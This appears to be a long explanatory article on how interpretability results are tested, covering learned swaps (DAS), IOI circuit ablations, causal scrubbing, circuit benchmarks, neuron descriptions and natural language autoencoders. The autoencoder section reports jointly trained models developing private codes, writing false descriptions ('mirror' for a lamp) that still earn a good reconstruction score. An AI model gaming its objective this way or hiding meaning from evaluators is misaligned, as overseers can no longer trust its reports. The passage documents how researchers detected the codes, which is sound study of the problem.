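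Tanyel and Ayvaz found a better explanation in the training objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training can favor effects larger than the network's own. They replaced it with a squared error that is smallest when the swap has the same effect as replacing the whole input, and kept everything else the same, including the random starting points, across fourteen models. With cross-entropy, the typical effect at the last state was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. With the squared error, it was typically within 3% of the whole state's effect. The excess from cross-entropy training persisted on new IOI templates, appearing in all 13 cases.

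Earlier in the network, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region tested in six small models. Training DAS with squared error to match the effect of the whole-state swap at the same place brought its effect close to that target. This agreement is no evidence that the learned direction is faithful, because DAS was trained to produce it. The difference between the two results shows that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the training objective.

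At 4,300 of these places, DAS had a significant positive effect, usually a small one, but whole-state patching did not. Much of the DAS effect came from changes in attention. A learned direction can make the final position attend more strongly to a place it would otherwise mostly ignore. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept every later attention pattern as it was in the base run, about three quarters of the total DAS effect at these places disappeared.

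### The CausalGym ranking

This excess can change how one reads a comparison of methods. CausalGym, a benchmark published in 2024, ranks methods for locating grammatical features by how strongly their interventions change the output, and DAS came first. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS's published scores with those for whole-state patching, a baseline in the benchmark, and found that the DAS score was typically two to three times as high.

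Tanyel and Ayvaz also found a mistake in the released code, which swapped the base and source positions in 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600 cases. After they corrected the code for the 19 affected tasks, simple methods such as the difference between class averages scored about as well as whole-state patching. DAS still beat every other method on all 19, at each of the five model sizes they tested.

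So the mistake did not create DAS's lead, but the lead isn't evidence that DAS finds features more precisely. Where DAS did best, its margin over whole-state patching accounted for essentially the whole gap between their scores. On CausalGym's selectivity score, which subtracts a method's result on a task with arbitrary labels, DAS also had no advantage over whole-state patching on the typical task, except in the two smallest of nine models.

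Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can fail to show that intervening on a learned direction has a larger effect than intervening on the whole state. Both interventions can score 100% even if the one on the learned direction moves the output three times as far.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect in three steps.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with a confidence interval. A state may matter only in combination with another, so also measure how much it adds when swapped together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger effect.
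2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference isn't reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

In each case, the experimenter should also repeat the learned swap with later attention patterns fixed. The whole check takes at most five runs of the network per pair of inputs. For the film review, it gives the following results, where 1 is the effect of replacing the whole review.

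| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Ratio | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | none | 0.01 |

The whole-state effects suggest that "sweet" at layer 8 matters more than "cherished" at layer 10, but the learned effects alone would lead a reader to conclude the opposite. Almost all of the excess at "cherished" comes from attention, while none of the excess at the last state does.

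The check works directly only if the algorithm predicts the source input's own answer. In the equality task it often doesn't, because the intervention should change only one comparison and whole-state patching replaces both. Benchmarks that require a swap to change one property of a city and leave the others alone have the same problem. An experimenter can avoid it by adding pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable under study.

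The ratio also measures only the size of an effect. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction moves the output as much as the whole state does, so its ratio is 1 and it passes the test. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, and there is good independent evidence that the network uses that direction.

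### What an evaluator should ask for

Anyone judging a claim based on a learned swap should first check what kind of map the researchers trained and what objective they used. A high IIA from a flexible non-linear map is almost no evidence on its own, since the same search may succeed on a network with random weights. A high IIA from a linear map means more, but the researchers should still report the effect of patching the whole state at the same place and on the same inputs. If a learned direction has a large effect where the whole state has none, they need to explain why.

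The test inputs should include names, templates and contexts that the search never used. For at least some swaps, the evaluator should also measure how far the new states lie from natural ones and check whether they activate later units that are inactive on every natural input with the same answer. A learned swap never changes a state by more than the full difference between base and source, so it can activate a hidden pathway that a check on activation size alone would miss.

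The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that don't depend on the learned swap. For the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues showed that the heads known to produce the order signal write to it. They also calculated, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The swap alone can support a claim that the behaviour can be changed at that place, which may be enough for steering a model, but it doesn't show that the network normally produces the behaviour there.

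## Removing parts of the network: ablation tests of circuits

A swap that researchers train to change the answer may act at a place the network doesn't normally use. Most ablations avoid this risk because they involve no training. The main test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it. Later work on the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has shown that the score on this test depends heavily on how the experimenter does the ablation.

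### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by working backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. They used path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on another sentence (here, one with three different names), but only along chosen routes to later parts of the network. The other heads keep their normal outputs, so this separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. If a replacement greatly reduced the logit difference, the route had probably carried information about who receives the drink.

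In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads have the following roles.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Write "John" at the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Record the same position, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring this signal to the final "to" and steer later heads away from John |
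| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names, but only matter much when the name movers are missing |

Separate experiments support several of these roles. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name, a different order of names, or both. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*, where each variable is 1 if that part of the signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The heads' outputs therefore seem to carry both position and name, and position has the larger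 effect.

The circuit includes only attention heads, and the network's MLPs run normally in every test. Wang and colleagues found that removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but the network could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first. The circuit's scores therefore measure how well the 26 heads do the task with every MLP intact.

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three different names. The average keeps information that is the same across sentences, such as the fact that a head outputs a name, and removes information that varies, such as which name it is. They used three different names because averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice. They also deleted the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads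 at words where the circuit doesn't use them, leaving only 1.1% of all combinations of head and word intact.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference of the whole network and *F*(*C*) the average when only circuit *C* is intact. *C* \ *K* is the circuit without a set of heads *K*. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
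- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| is small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit, there is a set *K* of other heads in it for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large.

The sets *K* are needed to handle redundant components. Suppose a network has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit with only one route is perfectly faithful. But if an experimenter removes that route from both the circuit and the network, the network can still do the task and the circuit can't, so the circuit is incomplete. If a circuit includes both routes, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary. Removing one route first, as *K*, shows that the other matters.

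For the IOI circuit, *F*(*M*) was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46. The circuit thus kept 87% of the network's logit difference.

### A smaller circuit with a better score

GPT-2 small has redundant components. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. One of the negative name movers also began to favour the right name. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

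They then built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers and with fewer duplicate token and induction heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the network's (within 3%). On faithfulness alone, this circuit, with half as many heads, would be a better explanation than the full one. But when they removed the name movers from both the network and the 13-head circuit, the network still had backup name movers and the circuit did not. The smaller circuit may have scored well partly because it left out the negative name movers, since losing heads that work against the right answer can offset losing heads that support it.

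The full circuit did well on completeness when *K* was a random set of heads or a whole class, such as all the name movers. But its 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues also searched for bad cases. They added heads to *K* one at a time, each time choosing the head that most increased the gap, and reached gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the network's whole logit difference. The sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The 13-head circuit had similarly large gaps under the same search. The full circuit is therefore more complete than the smaller one on random sets and whole classes, but it still leaves out something important.

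All 26 heads met the minimality criterion, but the criterion was easy to meet. For each head, Wang and colleagues had to find only one set *K* for which removing the head had an effect, and for some heads the effect was only about 1% of the network's logit difference.

### Choices in an ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation, including what to put in place of a deleted activation. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

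| Choice | Options | What speaks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, single units or learned features | Large parts are quicker to test, while small ones can separate several jobs done by one head |
| Nodes or edges | Change a part's output for everything after it (node), or only for one later part (edge) | Node ablation is simpler, while edge ablation has fewer side effects and suits a circuit defined by its connections |
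| Positions | All words or particular ones | Using all words is simpler, but a claim about where each head acts needs a test at those words |
| Circuit or remainder | Ablate the circuit or everything else | Ablating the circuit tests whether the network needs it, while ablating the remainder tests whether the circuit is enough |
| Direction | Delete information from a normal run, or restore it to a run on an altered input | Deleting it from the remainder forces the signal through the circuit, while restoring it to the circuit shows what can bring the answer back |

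Restoring information is a weaker test of whether a circuit is enough, because the restored signal can also pass through parts outside the circuit.

The choice of replacement value is more controversial. Replacing an activation with zero is easiest because it requires no data, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may depend on the activation having its usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. Using the average solves that problem, but the average of many activations may be a value the network never produces.

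*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends resampling, which replaces a part's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input. The post argues that researchers who call a part unimportant usually mean that its value on a particular input doesn't matter for the task, rather than that the network could do without the part. Resampling tests this claim directly because it keeps the part's usual range of values and breaks only the link with the current input.

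Li and Janson object that resampling can do two kinds of damage. Suppose a head outside the circuit normally signals "avoid John", and an experimenter replaces its output with one that signals "avoid Mary". The network loses a correct signal, which they call deletion, and receives a false one, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the network relied on the head.

Their alternative, optimal ablation, uses trained constants like those in their lens. A constant can't carry information about the input, and no other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than the best constant. This is because the damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage from its possible values, and at least one of those values must do no more damage than the average. For the median head or MLP on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacement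 with zeros, 33% as much as replacement with averages and 18% as much as resampling. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing causes most of the damage in the older methods.

Some studies instead use a matched counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with different names. This reduces spoofing because the two inputs are mostly the same, and on IOI it did only slightly more damage than optimal ablation. But researchers have to design suitable pairs for each task, and the matched input can reveal information about the original.

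Whether to use optimal ablation or resampling depends on what the experimenter wants to show. Optimal ablation is lenient, since training picks constants that help the circuit. A circuit that fails under optimal ablation therefore very probably lacks information that the network uses. If it fails only under resampling, the cause may be false signals from the resampled values. Because resampling is the harder test, passing it is stronger evidence that a circuit is sufficient.

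### How far the 87% moves

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit using other reasonable ablation methods. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every word, rather than only at those the circuit specifies, also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full network did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favored the wrong name.

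Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, so edge ablation at those words is the test that best fits their claim. The circuit's median score on this test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that if Wang and colleagues had obtained such scores, they would have been less confident and might have chosen a different circuit.

Even when the test replaced node activations at specific words with averages, the score rose with the number of sentences in the average. It was also higher when the sentence named the giver first than when it named the receiver first.

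It also varied widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the network on average by doing too well on some sentences and too badly on others. This makes the method of averaging important, as in an example with two sentences:

| | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit's score |
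|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across sentences, then divided the circuit's average by the network's. If the circuit's logit differences on two sentences are 3 and 1, and the network's are 4 and 0.5, this gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 0.5), or 89%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages instead gives 137.5%. The average of percentages is unstable because the network's logit difference is close to zero on some sentences. If it is 0.01 for the network and 1 for the circuit, that sentence scores 10,000%.

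Dividing the averages is steadier, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example, the two average logit differences are only 0.25 apart, although the circuit is off by 1 on one sentence and by 0.5 on the other. The average size of the error, 0.75, avoids this cancellation and doesn't involve dividing by small numbers. A report that gives a percentage should also give the average size of the error.

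### The right circuit depends on the ablation

Nobody knows the right circuit in a trained network, so a changed score might mean only that one kind of ablation is worse than another. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied small transformers whose weights are compiled from a program instead of trained, so that each network carries out known steps exactly.

One of these programs takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". The compiled network has two layers, and its second attention head receives a direct connection from the input. The head uses this connection only to get each letter's position in the string. Positions are the same for every string of a given length, so resampling the connection changes nothing, and by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit. Under zero ablation it is part of the circuit, because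 replacing the connection with zeros deletes the positions and breaks the program.

An earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits did not account for this. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the comparison treated the circuit for zero ablation as the correct one, so all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues changed two of the methods to work on edges and judged all three against the circuit for resampling. All three then found that circuit perfectly.

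The circuit for IOI is likewise not fully defined until someone specifies the ablation. Zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the network output a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over other sentences with names preserves that behavior, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

### Causal scrubbing

The three tests of the IOI circuit show whether its heads matter to the behaviour, but not whether they do what Wang and colleagues think they do. Causal scrubbing uses resampling to test both. The experimenter draws the explanation as a graph of variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. The explanation then implies which activations the experimenter can replace with activations from other inputs without affecting the behaviour.

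Suppose a network reads three numbers and answers "true" if the first or the second is above 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and no other part affects the answer. On the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenter can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. B's output can come from any input whose second number is above 3, and the output of every other part can come from any input at all. If the explanation is correct, the answer should still be "true".

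The full procedure works backwards through the network:

1. Pick an input at random and start from the network's output.
2. For each part that feeds into the output and has a variable in the explanation, pick a random input that gives the variable the same value.
3. For the parts that the explanation ignores, pick a random input without any restriction.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into the parts from step 2, and continue back to the input.
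5. Run the network with all these replacements, repeat for many inputs, and compare the average loss with normal.

A single run can combine many inputs. In Redwood Research's most detailed test, on a small network that checks whether brackets balance, it combined up to 51. The score is

(*L*_shuffled − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_shuffled − *L*_normal),

where *L*_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers.

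Unlike an interchange intervention, causal scrubbing keeps every variable the same and checks that performance doesn't change. It also runs the parts that the explanation omits on random inputs instead of the base input, so they can no longer help performance by computing the answer another way.

Causal scrubbing scores usually fall as an explanation becomes more specific, because it then permits more replacements. For the bracket network, an explanation of what three heads contribute scored 84% to 88% with details for some of the heads, and 72% with details for all three. An explanation in which every part of the network matters and stores its entire input permits no replacements, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the explanation is.

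Redwood Research also tested a common account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". In a two-layer language model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised account, in which the heads could match three tokens in a row instead of one and use more of the first layer's output, recovered 86%.

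A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part detects. An explanation that leaves out parts like the negative name movers may score too well, because randomising them removes their harmful effect on performance. Since the score compares average losses, errors on different inputs can also cancel.

A researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative. The explanations it tested, including one for IOI, did poorly enough that the team stopped working on interpretability within months. In this researcher's view, nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and researchers should judge their methods by how well they work on practical tasks. A commenter replied that the accepted explanation of modular addition had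 held up quite well under causal scrubbing. The failures are evidence that explanations which seem convincing can leave out much of what a network does, though a few failures can't show that better explanations of language models are impossible.

### Testing the circuit hypothesis

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

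- **Equivalence:** the circuit scores higher than the network on about half of the inputs. In symbols, |Pr(*s*(*C*) > *s*(*M*)) − ½| < 0.1, where *s* is the score on one input.
- **Independence:** after the experimenter removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores have no statistical relationship with the intact network's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge does more harm than removing most edges from randomly added paths, which presumably do nothing useful.

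They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled transformers and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The greater-than task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The docstring task is to predict the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
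| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences, so failing it is weak evidence against the IOI circuit. A circuit that scored 0.01 lower than the network on every sentence would fail, while one that scored 3 higher on half of the sentences and 3 lower on the rest would pass. Passing these tests means only that there was no significant violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

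Shi and colleagues' minimality result is more informative. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that each head matters under some condition, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not.

Two less strict tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, so its faithfulness isn't due to luck. Removing it also did more harm than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the network.

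In another comparison, however, the amount of harm was misleading. Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar sentence with different key words, and found that replacing only the IOI circuit's activations did more harm than replacing the whole network's. Replacing all the activations makes the network give its ordinary output for the other sentence, whereas replacing only the circuit's leaves two parts of the network processing different sentences. The effect disappeared when they replaced the activations with zeros instead. They conclude that the harm from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

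### Scoring methods across circuit sizes

A circuit's score also depends on its size, since including more of a network usually makes it easier to match. In MIB, the benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller and colleagues therefore score each method on a series of circuits, from 0.1% of the network's edges up to all of them. They replace everything outside the circuit with its state on a matched counterfactual input and define faithfulness as

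*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the network and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the network, 3 for the circuit and −4 for ∅, because the counterfactual exchanges the two names. MIB then gives 7/8, or 87.5%, whereas dividing 3 by 4 gives 75%.

Mueller and colleagues plot *f* against circuit size and calculate two scores from the curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and finding parts that help the network do the task raises the score. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, and zero is best. CMD suits a claim about faithfulness because it gets worse whether a circuit does better or worse than the network.

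A series of circuits that all matched the network would have a CPR of about 1. Higher values mean that the circuits exceed the network's preference for the right answer, and some methods score above 2 or even 3. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared two methods on twelve combinations of model and task and found that the higher CPR of one method came mostly from overshooting. That method had an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for the other.

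*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest broad comparison, for which three teams submitted eight new methods. Most of the established methods are versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge, instead of replacing the edges one by one. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the two inputs. The first three columns below show CMD, so lower is better. The last column shows how often a method ranks an edge from a known circuit above one from outside it, in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use that circuit for IOI.

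| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP with averages | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP with counterfactuals | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
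| Best new submission on CMD | 0.02 | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |

The best new submission improved EAP-IG partly by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of the data to another. It wasn't reliably better than older methods. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, it scored 0.45, while plain EAP with counterfactuals scored 0.09 (lower is better). Another team averaged the results of several methods and got the best CPR scores.

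The last column shows why a low CMD doesn't prove that a method has found the right edges. EAP with averages has a much worse CMD on GPT-2 small than EAP-IG on inputs, yet it ranks the edges of the known circuit better. The CMD comparison may be unfair to EAP with averages, because Arad and colleagues tested every circuit with counterfactual replacements, including those found using averages.

CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the easiest to understand, because circuits with up to 10% of the edges make up only about a tenth of the range of sizes. The score for random edges illustrates this. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at any size up to half the network, its CMD would still be about 0.75, not 1, because CMD interpolates linearly from there to the full network.

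*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that tests edges one at a time and drops those with little effect. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy when they were the same size as ACDC's, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. A reader interested in a particular small circuit therefore needs that circuit's value of *f* as well as the method's CMD.

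MIB's scores also combine inputs the network gets right with inputs it gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separates the two. The second group can be large. For example, the Gemma model in the benchmark gives wrong answers to 237 of the 586 harder science questions in the public test set. A circuit could match the network closely on the other 349 and still explain little about why the network makes those mistakes.

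## Testing explanations written in words

Language models now write many of the descriptions of what a network's parts do. Researchers also train them to translate whole activations into text, and users ask them to explain their own answers.

### Simulation and detection scores

Most automatic descriptions are of neurons, the single units of an MLP. An explainer model reads passages in which the neuron has a large activation, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a sentence or two about what the passages have in common. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released such a description for every neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These descriptions did about as well as a human expert's on automatic scores.

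To compute a simulation score, a second model reads the description and a new passage, then predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and real activations. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 0 score a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. Predictions of 0, 8, 0 and 0 score −0.33, although the predicted peak is only one token early.

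Detection is an easier test, in which a judge model reads the description and decides whether the neuron fires anywhere in a passage. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge decides which passages have the right tokens marked. Detection scores depend on the passages in the test. The description "text about computer security" may be enough for the judge to tell a neuron's passages from random ones, even if the neuron responds to a single password-cracking program. A fairer test would include passages about other security tools.

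### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

An MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. If the vector is (0, 2, −1) and the activation is 3, the neuron adds (0, 6, −3). Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat the neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Simulation, detection and fuzzing test whether a description predicts the activation, but not whether it captures the effect of the vector.

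The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), shows how much this can leave out. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt concerns either of two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, generated with Choi and colleagues' method, doesn't include the name. The neuron's activation is negative when it adds "John", so it adds the reverse of its fixed vector. Someone who read the vector without checking the sign would get the effect backwards.

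Shone and Dunlap read these output vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs may therefore be simpler than the inputs they respond to, although this conclusion depends partly on how reliable the lens is.

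The same gap affects the learned features of sparse autoencoders. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers reported preliminary work in which features had similar-looking descriptions, but only some changed the model's output when used for steering. Anyone who wants to control a model with a feature therefore needs to test the feature's effect on the output.

### Goodfire's evaluation

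Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader evaluation at the interpretability company Goodfire, reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents experimented on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A judge predicts from the description whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
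| A model simulates the neuron's strong activations, and these replace the real ones | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off |
| A model uses the description to write text that should make the neuron fire | The text fires the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The second test is more demanding than a correlation because the simulated activations must be roughly the right size. Suppose switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and at most 0.08 of this can be recovered. Recovering 73% of that 0.08 would undo about 0.058 of the increase. But the network still multiplies the simulated activation by the neuron's own vector, so a description of the "John" neuron could score perfectly without including the name, as long as it predicted when the neuron fires.

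The descriptions also work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% for each neuron. Tigges and colleagues argue that these account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's output. The model sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

That figure comes from one model, and the experiment did not alter an expert that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share but many more neurons in total. Descriptions that work only for the strongest activations would probably leave out much of what such models need.

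### Natural language autoencoders

A description of a neuron covers one unit on many inputs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes everything it can about one activation from one input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It trains two models together:

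1. The researchers run the model under study on some text, record an activation from a middle or late layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. They insert the activation into a fixed prompt in place of one token. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, reads this prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. It has just the layers up to the one that produced the activation.
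4. The researchers calculate the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations.
5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, or

FVE = 1 − (average rebuilding error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

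If activations lie an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the rebuilding error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect rebuilding gives 1.

Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, so both copies first learned from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. The FVE after this step was about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Opus wrote the summaries in response to a prompt about what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the text. The verbalizer had therefore learned to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts before the rebuilding error affected its training.

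### Why good rebuilding does not make the text true

The rebuilding error penalises a description only if the reconstructor produces the wrong activation, so a false statement that the reconstructor does not use leaves the error unchanged. The verbalizer could also repeat the input, or use words in a sense that only the reconstructor can decode.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much individual claims matter in a released NLA for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect rebuilding. Dingeto then replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, as one might replace one king's name with another's. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims affected the rebuilding by more than the chosen threshold, and stricter and looser thresholds gave figures between 1.6% and 4.2%. The rebuilding held up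 when the whole description was paraphrased but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. The score therefore depended on the general subject and hardly at all on particular facts.

The 2% is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. A control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Simple classifiers also read specific facts from the activations about three times less accurately than the general subject, so the activations probably didn't contain many of the details in the descriptions.

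Dingeto found a different failure in small artificial examples, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the activation represented a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to turn "mirror" back into the lamp's activation. The description would be false but would still help the reconstructor rebuild the activation. Dingeto exposed the codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had been trained separately. The share of claims in the affected positions that mattered to the rebuilding fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still mattered.

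Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the NLAs for Claude models by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but translating "mirror" into French would preserve the code in the example. A separately trained reconstructor is therefore a better test.

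Even when a claim is true and improves the reconstruction, this shows only that the activation contains the information, not that the network uses it. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer something from the activation that the original model never inferred.

### Errors in the descriptions, and how researchers checked them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions make many false claims about the input. For a text about Korean historical records, one description wrongly stated that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.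 As training improved the FVE, the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

These checks compare a description with the model's input text. They can't verify a claim about the model's internal reasoning, so the researchers looked for other evidence in each case they studied.

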